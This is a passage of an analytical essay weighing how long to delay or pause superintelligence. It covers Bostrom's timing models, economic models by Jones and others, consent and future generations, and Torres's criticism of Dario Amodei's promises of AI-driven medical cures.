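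Bostrom is more favourable to a pause when he lets the speed of safety research vary. He expects this research to go fastest just after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), because researchers can then test the real system. His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is therefore to reach AGI quickly and then delay its release. He assumes that the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months after AGI is built, 25% for the following year and more slowly after that. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If a launch today would carry a 50% risk, developers in this scenario should pause for about 16 months between building AGI and releasing it.

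He also considers developers who do not know how dangerous their system is but can test it. In the same scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. A 17% risk is about the same as in one round of Russian roulette, but Bostrom rejects the comparison because people who refuse superintelligence will still die, while refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe.

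Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early to be useful, move the work to military projects or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading company uses its lead for extra safety work, since such a pause ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, so a 16-month pause would need an agreement between rivals or government action.

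Other models also leave room for delay. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024) added safety research to Jones's model. After correcting a programming error in 2025, Houlden found cases where a pause is best. Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021) found that humanity could reasonably accept a risk of a few percent, but that people who care only about their own survival should accept more.

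### Future generations and consent

A risk of extinction matters far more if people who are not yet born count too. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, a ten-year delay takes away one part in 100,000 of its future. The delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be justified on this view.

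In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader recalculated the best delay for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years. Bostrom replied to similar objections that the interests of existing people are only one part of his more complex view. That is a fair defence of the calculation, but if a modest concern for later generations changes the answer this much, the calculation is a poor guide for anyone who has that concern.

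Jones does count future people. He finds that without longer life, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives more weight to the future. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can instead rise above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. But this assumes that nobody would ever find the same treatments without AI. If people would find them within a century or two anyway, taking the risk would endanger the whole future to get longer lives only a century or two sooner.

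The mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the people who would bear the risk have not agreed to it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who offers to save a family five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver clearly needs the passengers' permission. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström argues that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent.

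Surgery is a misleading comparison here because a patient decides only for themselves. People of different ages would want different dates. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with six years left should want to launch now, but someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date, since the old and sick have the least time to wait. But an earlier date would impose more risk on children, who have the most years to lose and cannot consent.

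Another reader pointed out that Bostrom's arithmetic gives the same answer if superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and lets the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would call that acceptable. Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises, not what risk people should accept. He told a different critic that such calculations can inform a decision regardless of who has the right to make it.

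### Could slower AI deliver the same medicine?

The case for hurrying is weaker if people can get the treatments without superintelligence. AI that designs drugs or predicts how cells behave does not need to run companies or improve itself, so developers could keep building it while delaying more general systems. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk of extinction drops from 29% to 12% if the same fall in death rates would arrive 20 years later without the risk, and part of that 12% is accepted for the sake of faster economic growth.

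Bostrom agrees that other medical advances would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if people knew the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. But he never estimates how likely such an advance is, and one reader complained that the paper examines the speed of safety research in far more detail. Bostrom replied to another reader that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He took this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

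How much a pause in AI would delay new treatments also depends on what limits medical progress. If clinical trials take ten years, a two-year pause need not delay treatments by two years, provided that researchers use the time to test drugs they already have. More money for trials could therefore save lives during a pause.

### Torres's criticism of Amodei

Dario Amodei has made the best-known public promise that AI will soon save lives on a huge scale. In a November 2026 video, he said that ending major diseases might take five, ten or fifteen years, but "we’re going to try to do it as fast as we can". The philosopher Émile Torres calls such promises misleading in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap* (2026). According to Torres, Amodei's real aim is to replace the human condition with a "posthuman" one, and talk of curing disease is marketing. As evidence, Torres cites a passage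 in *Machines of Loving Grace* where Amodei looks forward to people controlling their weight, appearance and reproduction.

The passage is weak evidence of a hidden plan. Amodei published it in 2024 and wrote in it that people should be free to choose what they become. A cure for cancer would also be equally useful whatever its inventor wanted. But Torres is right to separate curing diseases from changing the human condition, because the two justify very different risks. For someone with 40 years left who values every year equally, cures that prevented half of all deaths would add about eight years and justify a risk of up to 17%. Cures that prevented 90% of deaths would justify only 40%, compared with 97% for a lifespan of 1,400 years. Accepting a risk in return for cures therefore doesn't mean accepting the much larger risk that might be worth taking to live for centuries.

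Torres also asks whether AI is worth the damage, such as more frequent cyberattacks, that it may do before any cures arrive. Amodei could reply that he takes such dangers seriously. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he discusses misuse, loss of control and concentration of power at length, as Häggström acknowledges, but he insists that developers have to keep going. If rivals would build the same systems anyway, a pause by Anthropic alone might save nobody. But that argument does not depend on longer life, and it gives no reason to oppose an agreement among all the leading companies to slow down.

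The high value that Jones places on life is also a reason to spend heavily on safety. Jones values a life at about $10 million, so lowering everyone's risk of death by one percentage point would be worth $100,000 a person. For the United States that is about $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, lists a later paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk from AI.
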